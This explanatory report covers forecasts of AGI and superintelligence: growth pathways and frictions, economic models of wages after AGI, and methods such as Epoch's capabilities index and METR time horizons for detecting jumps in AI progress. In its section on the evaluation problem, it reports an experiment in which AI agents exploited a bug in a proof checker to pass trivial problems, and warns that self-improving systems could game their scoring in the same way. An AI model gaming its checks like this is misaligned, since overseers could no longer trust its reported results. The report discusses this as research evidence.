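Nobody could run the ten-year comparison, so the definition cannot serve as a test. Genewein and colleagues accept that people might not easily recognise an ASI. A system that matched the best expert in every field would be well beyond their AGI but still well short of their ASI. Morris and colleagues use ASI to mean a general system that outperforms every individual human, so a forecast of ASI in their sense could come true years before one in Genewein and colleagues' sense.

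### Four pathways from AGI to ASI

Developers could continue scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more compute. This is the only one of the four pathways Genewein and colleagues describe that has a record long enough for forecasters to fit a trend to. The simplest argument for it is that thinking is a kind of search through possible explanations or plans, and more compute allows more search. But blind search fails on almost any realistic problem. Even the strongest chess programs examine a tiny fraction of possible games and depend on choosing well which moves to examine. Past gains came from better ways of guiding the search as well as from more compute, so the record doesn't establish that compute alone is enough.

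Researchers might instead find a new paradigm, such as a very different kind of network or chip. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from gradual changes to current methods, such as letting models keep learning after training. They expect AGI itself to require some of these gradual changes. A new paradigm is nearly impossible to forecast, because anyone who could describe it in detail would already have done much of the work of developing it.

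Superintelligence could also come from collectives of AGI systems, organised as automated companies or markets. A company could copy an experienced AI worker, memories included, as many times as its compute allowed. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management. However, human groups benefit from differences among their members, and a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

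The standard for ASI makes this pathway difficult. A crowd of average people, however large, would not outperform 20,000 physicists at physics, so a collective of systems at exactly the human median probably wouldn't either. Genewein and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, but they leave open which problems a collective of such systems could solve.

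The remaining pathway is recursive improvement, in which AI helps produce better AI, which then helps more. This has begun in a limited way. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Genewein and colleagues also include improvement through data and through specialisation. An example of improvement through data is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from its own games. In improvement through specialisation, a group of agents could divide up its work and use the resources this saves to specialise further. Such loops could accelerate or fade out quickly, and there is no earlier case from which to estimate which is more likely.

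### The growth figures and their assumptions

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends of the past decade. Better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10. Tenfold growth each year for ten years gives a factor of 10 billion. For every copy of an AI system that someone can run today, it would then be possible to run more copies than there are people on Earth.

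They also estimate how fast the cost of a fixed job falls, such as a computation that needs $1 billion of compute today. Spending more on hardware doesn't make a job cheaper, so they count only improvements in hardware (1.5×) and algorithms (3×). Together these reduce the cost by a factor of 4.5, which they lower to 4. The table adds two slower rates for comparison.

| Yearly fall in cost | After 6 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
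|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | $244,000 | $15,000 | $954 |
| Twofold | $15.6 million | $3.9 million | $977,000 |
| 1.5-fold (hardware only) | $88 million | $39 million | $17 million |

Genewein and colleagues argue that even if the best models stopped improving, work that only today's most expensive AI runs can do would become cheap and standardised, as factory goods did. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization". One of their examples of such work is converting a half-million-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

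The growth in spending is the weakest assumption. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise about 9,500-fold in a decade, from $100 billion a year to roughly $950 trillion, which is several times today's world economy. This could only happen if AI made the economy far larger in the meantime. If spending stayed constant, effective compute would still grow about 3.4 million-fold in ten years on the same figures, but that is about 3,000 times less than 10 billion-fold.

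Small errors in the rates also compound. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year instead of threefold, which alone would change the ten-year total about a thousandfold. The price of reaching a fixed test score has recently fallen 5- to 13-fold a year, faster than the paper's cost estimate. This is partly because of price competition, and companies can't cut their margins forever.

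Their cost calculation applies to repeating today's work. If most useful work comes to require much larger models, the typical bill may not fall at all. In cybersecurity, for instance, cheaper AI would lead attackers and defenders to use more of it. Companies may also devote much of the new compute to research rather than to serving customers. Growth in effective compute may bring only modest gains in ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, tenfold annual growth produces one step a year.

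### What could slow each pathway

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions. They match most of them to particular pathways, and their descriptions suggest where the others would matter.

| Friction | What would go wrong | Pathways it would slow most |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good new training data | Scaling; recursive improvement, if models learn from their own poor output |
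| Resource demand | Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Scaling; collectives; recursive improvement |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's methods stop short of AGI or ASI | Scaling |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | New paradigms; recursive improvement |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems that learn from human concepts can't form new ones | Scaling; recursive improvement |
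| Evaluation problem | Nobody can reliably score general ability above human level | Scaling; recursive improvement |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or companies hold back progress after accidents or public opposition | All four |

They also mention two obstacles outside this list. Coordinating a large collective may cancel most of the benefit of adding members. A new paradigm may show its value only at great scale, so somebody would have to spend heavily on an unproven method, using chips and software designed for the old paradigm.

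Good human-written text could run out this decade, and models that train naively on their own output tend to get worse. But developers can use extra compute to improve a model's answers and train the next model on the best of them, or let models learn in simulations. Genewein and colleagues reasonably conclude that a shortage of data may slow scaling without ending it. Resource demand is also partly an engineering problem. As developers connect more chips, moving data between them can take longer than the calculations, and each additional chip contributes less.

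On research getting harder, they cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company with AI researchers could run 18 times as many after about 15 months. Part of that growth comes from extra spending. On a fixed budget, it would take almost two years, which is still much faster than training people. But more researchers can't make a slow experiment finish sooner, so this argument applies only to the mental part of research.

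Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, proposed the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI models may struggle to go beyond the concepts in their training data. For example, a modern model trained on an enormous amount of text, all written before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. If current models have the same limitation, they would need to form new concepts from observations and test them against the physical world, which takes as long as the experiments do. This would slow recursive improvement in particular. The thought experiment is weak support for the hypothesis, since people also took centuries and many new observations to get from pre-Newtonian physics to general relativity.

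There is firmer evidence for the evaluation problem. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and many others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats. A system that improves itself by raising its score could exploit a flaw in its scoring in the same way, and people will find this harder to notice as the system becomes more capable.

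A deliberate slowdown depends on political choices. Rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute would affect scaling most directly, while a ban on automated AI research would target recursive improvement. Competition between companies and states works against both measures.

Most of the remedies that Genewein and colleagues suggest rely on AI itself, for example to generate data, make research more efficient or write new tests. These remedies are plausible while AI is improving quickly, but if several frictions slow its progress at once, the remedies will arrive later too.

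### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

Having AGI is different from having enough compute to run it throughout the economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds this distinction into a formal model. For each kind of work:

work done = human labour + (compute used / α)

Here α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human labour. If no machine can do the work, α is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for *every* kind of work. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praise this definition for making a rigorous economic argument possible.

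Restrepo's figures suggest that there could be a long gap between the first AGI and an economy that no longer needs people. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹. If replacing a worker took as much compute as a brain, those computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. The estimate for computers dates from early 2023, so capacity is much larger now, and AI may need far less compute than a brain for many jobs. Even so, AGI could exist for years before there was enough compute to replace billions of workers.

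The model divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, meaning that its price rises without limit as the economy expands unless the amount of it keeps increasing. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. The other type is supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, and the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Restrepo proves that if compute keeps growing, AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work. If one bottleneck job were still done only by people, its value would keep rising until automating it was worth almost any amount of compute.

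In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output then becomes:

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output per unit of compute. Suppose *H* is 100 units and each unit produces $1.

| Compute (*Q*) | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
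| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

People keep working and earning, because replacing them would use up valuable compute. But nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job, so wages stop rising while output continues to grow. The same limit applies to supplementary work, since higher wages there would make automation worthwhile. Nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute.

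Output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does the science, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where a higher β means new ideas become harder to find more quickly. With β = 2 and compute growing 20% a year, output grows 30% a year. Restrepo finds no growth explosion, but this follows from assuming that compute grows at a steady rate. A model in which AI speeds up the growth of compute could produce a different result.

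Genewein and colleagues' tenfold growth should not be put into this formula, because the result would be an economy that grows at least tenfold every year. For physical work, Restrepo treats *Q* as a bundle of compute and energy, and requires machines that AI can control. Power stations and robots multiply much more slowly than effective compute, so they would probably limit how fast the economy grows.

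The model also allows the same AGI to arrive with or without a jump in its economic effects. If compute is scarce, firms automate jobs gradually and total wages rise along the way. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the obstacle, each breakthrough can eliminate a type of job at once, and wages can fall suddenly.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, focus on a race between automation and the growth of capital, such as machines and data centres. In their model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. More capital helps workers by making their labour relatively scarce.

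Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. Labour stops being scarce once the automated share of tasks reaches *K* / (*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens at 10/11, or about 91%. In one of their examples, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

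| Scenario | Automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Tasks that only people can do shrink by 1% a year | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages rise nearly as fast |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse; output growth settles at 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; fast growth starts sooner |
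| Burst of automation | Machines quickly learn many tasks, but some always remain | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 18% is an illustration and shouldn't be read as a forecast. It comes from a short formula:

growth = (*A* − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

Each unit of capital produces *A* units of output a year, people discount the future at rate ρ, capital wears out at rate δ, and η measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If *A* were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%.

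In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI, but "before AGI" here means an economy in which computers do no work. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages after the collapse likewise equal what they would have been with no automation. Both models therefore allow workers to lose everything they had gained from earlier automation, and neither guarantees that wages will stay above today's level.

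Restrepo's guarantee also fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land or energy, because people would have to compete with AI for them. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and growth eventually stops. When they instead let AI automate research, growth can accelerate without limit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models of this kind and fairly calls their output predictions "radically assumption-sensitive".

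### What could keep human labour scarce

Many economists doubt that the most demanding kind of post-AGI economy will arrive soon, because production is a chain of tasks limited by its weakest links. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these tasks. In a model of this type, an unlimited supply of software would make the United States only about 2% richer, since software accounts for about 2% of its output.

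Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit such a model to American data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, summarises their results as showing that output would be about 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion would perhaps be detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, thinks even that is too slow and expects at least 30%, because automation will come earlier than the model allows. Jones and Tonetti call their draft preliminary, and a model fitted to decades in which AI did little work may not be a good guide to AGI, but the idea of weak links doesn't depend on their exact numbers.

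Physical work could be a weak link. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to Restrepo's equations and finds that human labour remains necessary, even with unlimited compute, if there is one essential physical task that machines can never do. If compute is limited, human labour also remains necessary when that task can be automated but doing so is very expensive. So a system could meet a definition of AGI that covers only mental work while the economy still depends on workers such as electricians.

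Checking AI's work could be another bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human verification as the one that remains. Firms that use far more AI labour than people can oversee would produce work that looks valuable but isn't, and the damage would build up in the economy. This is an economic version of the evaluation problem, and it would apply even if AI could do every task.

Regulation and custom could permanently reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages rising even after machines could do everything. Slowing automation can also help workers, but the economy gives up a growing share of its potential output. A country could therefore have AGI, use it widely and still choose to keep depending on human labour.

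## Measuring a jump against the trend before it

Genewein and colleagues assume in their growth figures that the rates of the past decade will continue. To detect a jump, a forecaster has to estimate the earlier trend and measure how far above it the new result lies.

### The size of a level jump

The size of a level jump is the gain above trend divided by the earlier yearly rate:

jump in years = (actual gain − expected gain) / earlier gain per year

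The result is the number of years of progress that arrived at once. Suppose a new model beats the last record by 16 points, half a year after that record was set. If the record had been rising by 8 points a year, the expected gain was 4 points. The model is 12 points above trend, which puts it 1.5 years ahead. If the record had been rising by 15 points a year, the expected gain was 7.5 points, and the remaining 8.5 points put the model only about 0.6 years ahead. The same release therefore counts as a larger jump when earlier progress was slower.

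Measuring a jump in years gives the same result whether an index runs from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 1,000. The result still depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete has doubled every four months, from 15 minutes to 2 hours within a year, and four months later a new model completes a 16-hour task. Counted in doublings, the model gained three when one was expected from the trend, so it is eight months ahead. Counted in hours, the earlier rate was 1.75 hours a year, so a gain of 14 hours puts the model more than seven years ahead. After a year of steady doubling, the first calculation is clearly more sensible, but with real data it is often unclear which scale to use.

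### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, applies this formula to the history of technology. In its example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention then reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years.

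AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They counted jumps equal to at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and called those of at least 100 years "large". They used their judgement to decide which jumps were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

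Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least 10 years and 12 contained a large, robust one. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. About 1 in 70 new data points was a large, robust jump, and each trend had roughly one per thousand years. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, although the researchers may have missed some in trends they followed only briefly. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which separately examined 50 technologies, found 12 with big jumps. It guessed that about 4 of the 50 (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and said that even this share may be too high.

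*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events one by one, and several patterns bear on AI. Some jumps came from crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because they couldn't fly far enough. When they could finally cross the ocean in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best liners. Anyone who had followed both range and speed could have predicted this jump. Nuclear weapons also depended on a threshold, the critical mass for a chain reaction, as well as on newly discovered physics and enormous spending. They were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than any earlier explosive.

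Other jumps began a faster trend. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity, which is conducting electricity without resistance, by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and after the jump it rose by almost 6 degrees a year.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the assumed trend, as the steamship *Great Eastern* shows. It was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a constant or exponential rate. But the size of British warships had followed a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a particular date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. It was also a commercial failure, so its record size was little evidence of how useful ships had become. Across the whole study, 13 of 16 trends in single features such as size had a jump, compared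 with 2 of 6 trends in how well a product did its job.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of 10 years. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, although only two years of earlier results were available for comparison. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that no argument the group has seen justifies expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, but it leaves the question open.

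This is useful evidence against assuming that AI will make a century of progress overnight. It is much weaker evidence about smaller jumps. ChatGPT is only four years old, and a model two years ahead of trend would surprise almost everyone, but AI Impacts' method wouldn't count it. Detecting jumps of that size requires a measure that covers many models and doesn't run out of difficult questions.

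### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI built such a measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since the best models soon outgrow any single benchmark, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind, joins many of them together using one equation:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

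*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases. σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and Model A scores 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. On the S-curve, these scores put A's capability 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. If Model B scores 73% on the new benchmark, its capability is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 2 units above A's capability, even if nobody tested B on the old benchmark.

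A computer finds the values that best fit all the available scores at once. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Epoch AI then rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

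In data that Epoch AI retrieved on 1 September 2026, the record was 162.5, set in June by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The record had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By mid-August the trend line had reached 164.5 and no newer model had beaten Claude Fable 5, so the record was almost two months behind trend. The data don't include GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after they were retrieved. The trend line reaches about 169 if extended to early December, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175. A new record would then have to exceed about 175 to be clearly above the trend.

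### How METR estimates time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of task an AI system can complete. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To set each task's length, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR relies on experts' estimates instead.

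An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR checks whether the system got credit for any task by cheating. It then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project. A developer who knows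 the code would often be much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't equal a day of that developer's work.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days (about 3.6-fold growth a year) across all models since 2019, and 130.8 days (about 6.9-fold a year) for models since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute and they can no longer scale up that training so quickly.

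The newest models fail too few of METR's tasks for it to measure their horizons reliably. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A level jump could therefore occur above 16 hours without METR being able to measure its size.

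### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures for a faster trend. These were ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning programs. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with *y* as the score and *t* as the time in years.

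| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models can have a different level and a different rate |
| Bent line | A line with at most one bend | The rate can change once |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The rate rises steadily |
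| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ, with *p* above 1 | The rate keeps rising, at a pace set by *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | The rate grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*) | The score becomes infinite at date *t*₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on later data. For ECI, the researchers first fitted the curves to results up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the scores that followed. They then repeated this, adding one result at a time. Before seeing the test results, they chose the average error over the next six months as the main measure. The calculation squares the errors, so larger ones count more.

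The researchers also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best score day by day, and one of these filled the gaps between records with straight lines so that frequent small releases wouldn't look like faster progress. To test each top-ranked curve, they removed single results or short stretches of data and checked whether another curve then ranked higher. The main conclusions held for all four versions.

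Progress on ECI, time horizons and mathematics had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line. Across all three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast.

Epoch AI made this split after reasoning models had appeared. In June 2024, a forecaster could have fitted a straight line or an exponential, but not a separate line for reasoning models, which no company had yet released. The result is therefore strong evidence about what happened, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

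The study also doesn't show which curve progress will follow. On each measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well as the split, yet a straight line keeps rising at the same rate while a hyperbola reaches infinity on a fixed date. The split doesn't prove that reasoning itself caused the change either, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months.

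WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. This may be because developers have not concentrated on training models for the benchmark's setting, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

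### Why the published rates and dates differ

Epoch AI has published several other figures for the same acceleration.

| Analysis | Measure | Date of change | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Early version of ECI | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | ECI | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | METR time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 |
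| Epoch AI, April 2026 | ECI, time horizon, mathematics | First reasoning models | 2 to 3 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | ECI | September 2024 | 2.3 (14 points a year against 6) |

Reasoning models could have caused the acceleration even though the April 2024 dates come before OpenAI released the first ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. The method probably explains most of the difference. A bent line has no gap at the bend, so it can't represent a sudden step. If the data contain one, the best-fitting bend moves earlier so that the line can reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI's two separate lines from September 2026 show the effect. Extended backwards, the steeper line for reasoning models meets the line for other models in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A single bent line drawn through both groups would therefore tend to bend well before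 September 2024.

The bent line also spreads the step over the following months, so its two slopes can't be compared directly with those of the separate lines. The September analysis also leaves out models from before 2023, which Epoch AI's earlier work included.

On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models (137.3 against 132.6). This level jump equals roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate of about 6.4 points a year. The faster trend since then has mattered far more. The record now rises 14 points a year, so about every seven months its lead over the old trend grows by another nine months of progress at the old rate.

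Nobody could have been confident of this from the first release, o1-mini. It scored 136.6, about four points above the trend line for other models but within that line's 90% prediction interval, which reached 137.7. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, well above the interval's upper limit, which had risen to 139.2 by then. These intervals use data from after both releases, so it would have been even harder to tell at the time.

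### Few models and a short past

These trends are based on few data points. Epoch AI fitted its lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 others. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first noticed signs of faster growth in 2024 based on six models.

With so few data points, whether a gain counts as a jump can depend on the choice of baseline. GPT-4 led ECI for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. A forecaster who took those two records as the trend would have expected about 0.3 points a year. Six weeks later, GPT-4 Turbo set a new record with a gain of 1.1 points, more than three years of progress on that trend. But against Epoch AI's line for the whole period, GPT-4 Turbo was slightly below trend. The scores are also uncertain.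 GPT-4's 90% interval is more than nine points wide, which equals almost a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used simulated data to test how quickly its method would detect an acceleration. Under moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. If progress sped up in 20 out of 100 periods and the method caught every case, it would also raise about 30 false alarms, so only 40% of its warnings would be correct. On the real data, the method did not flag the 2024 change because the ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2.

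Claude Mythos Preview is an example of this uncertainty. Todd reports that it seemed to represent about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of ECI, which would put it four months ahead of trend. Outside estimates, which converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale, placed it about on trend, so the two results aren't independent measurements. Much of the difference may come from comparing the model with different trends. Anthropic's models had been behind the best models from other companies, so a new one could be far above Anthropic's own trend and only level with the industry's. Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was the most plausible explanation, and that the next one or two major releases would be more informative than Mythos alone.

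### Benchmarks that change along with the models

Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models they have or expect soon. They drop tests that every model passes and add tests that models are starting to pass. In mid-2026, Epoch AI added 13 benchmarks to its collection in one batch, seven of which are used to calculate ECI. Existing scores can change as a result. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead.

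This could produce a false acceleration. Suppose AI capability rises steadily, but from 2024 researchers write many new tests of multi-step mathematics and programming, the skills that developers of reasoning models train most heavily. A small improvement in general ability might then raise scores a lot. ECI's equation uses α to allow some benchmarks to be more sensitive than others, but it assumes that they all follow the same S-curve and measure the same underlying ability. To the extent that they don't, the index will partly reflect the change in tests.

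METR's time horizons could have a similar problem, because its suite joins a set of very short tasks to much longer ones, and models moved from the first set to the second as they improved. If so, the 2024 speedup in both measures is weaker confirmation than it appears. The steady result on WeirdML, a single benchmark, fits this explanation, but it fits Epoch AI's equally well. A fixed set of varied tasks, hard enough to stay useful for several years, would help distinguish the two explanations.

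### Scales without natural units

Equal steps on ECI represent equal gains in capability only by assumption. Under the S-curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The order of the models would hardly change, but the measured acceleration could, because it depends on the distances between them.

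Time horizons have a natural unit, but that doesn't make them a direct measure of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability score predicts the time horizon in minutes fairly well:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

The fit explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Each fixed step in *C* therefore multiplies the horizon, so the same models appear to improve steadily on ECI and explosively when the horizon is measured in hours. Neither scale is more correct. Steady progress on ECI would produce a steep curve of time horizons in hours, so that curve is not evidence of a jump. Epoch AI avoids mistaking it for one by testing the logarithm of the time horizon.

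### Mathematics and code

The measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can train models with automatic checks. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without these checks, such as writing a persuasive report or managing a difficult client.

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. It also found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. A system can be behind in one field and still improve at the same rate, so a lower level alone matters little to the study of jumps. But the evidence for a change of rate in 2024 comes mainly from work that computers can grade, and the one programming benchmark with tight limits on attempts and tools didn't show the change. The evidence therefore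 doesn't support applying the two- to threefold figure to AI capability in general.

### An audit of the forecasting evidence

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) that the public data couldn't support the forecast. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven have both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 systems with private weights, including all those from 2026. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights has a time horizon in the audit.

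These gaps are a serious problem for predicting capability from compute, but they matter less for the ECI and METR trends, which compare scores with dates. Some of the gaps also come from Costa's sample, which has no models with downloadable weights, although METR's log of updates shows that it has tested several, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%, came from METR. This is partly because the audit was originally meant to connect compute with time horizons, and a sample built around ECI would have looked different. The concentration still matters because if METR's tasks are unrepresentative in some way, all 52 results share the flaw and can't confirm one another as results from separate organisations could.

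Costa compared, on a logarithmic scale, the time horizons of seven models that METR had measured with both the old and new versions of its task suite. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so the same progress looks about a fifth faster on the new version. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days under the old version to 131 under the new one. Dividing 165 by Costa's more precise estimate of 1.206 gives 137 days, so the new tasks alone could account for most of the change. Seven models are too few to be sure. Costa calculates that METR would need about 31 models measured on both versions to reliably detect a 10% difference between the scales.

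## Predicting abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

ECI and METR's time horizons measure models that already exist. A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would like to know beforehand what the new model will be able to do, and so would a government worried about dangerous abilities. Before a model is trained, researchers can forecast very accurately what its average error at predicting text will be, but they find it much harder to forecast whether it will succeed at a particular task.

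### What scaling laws predict

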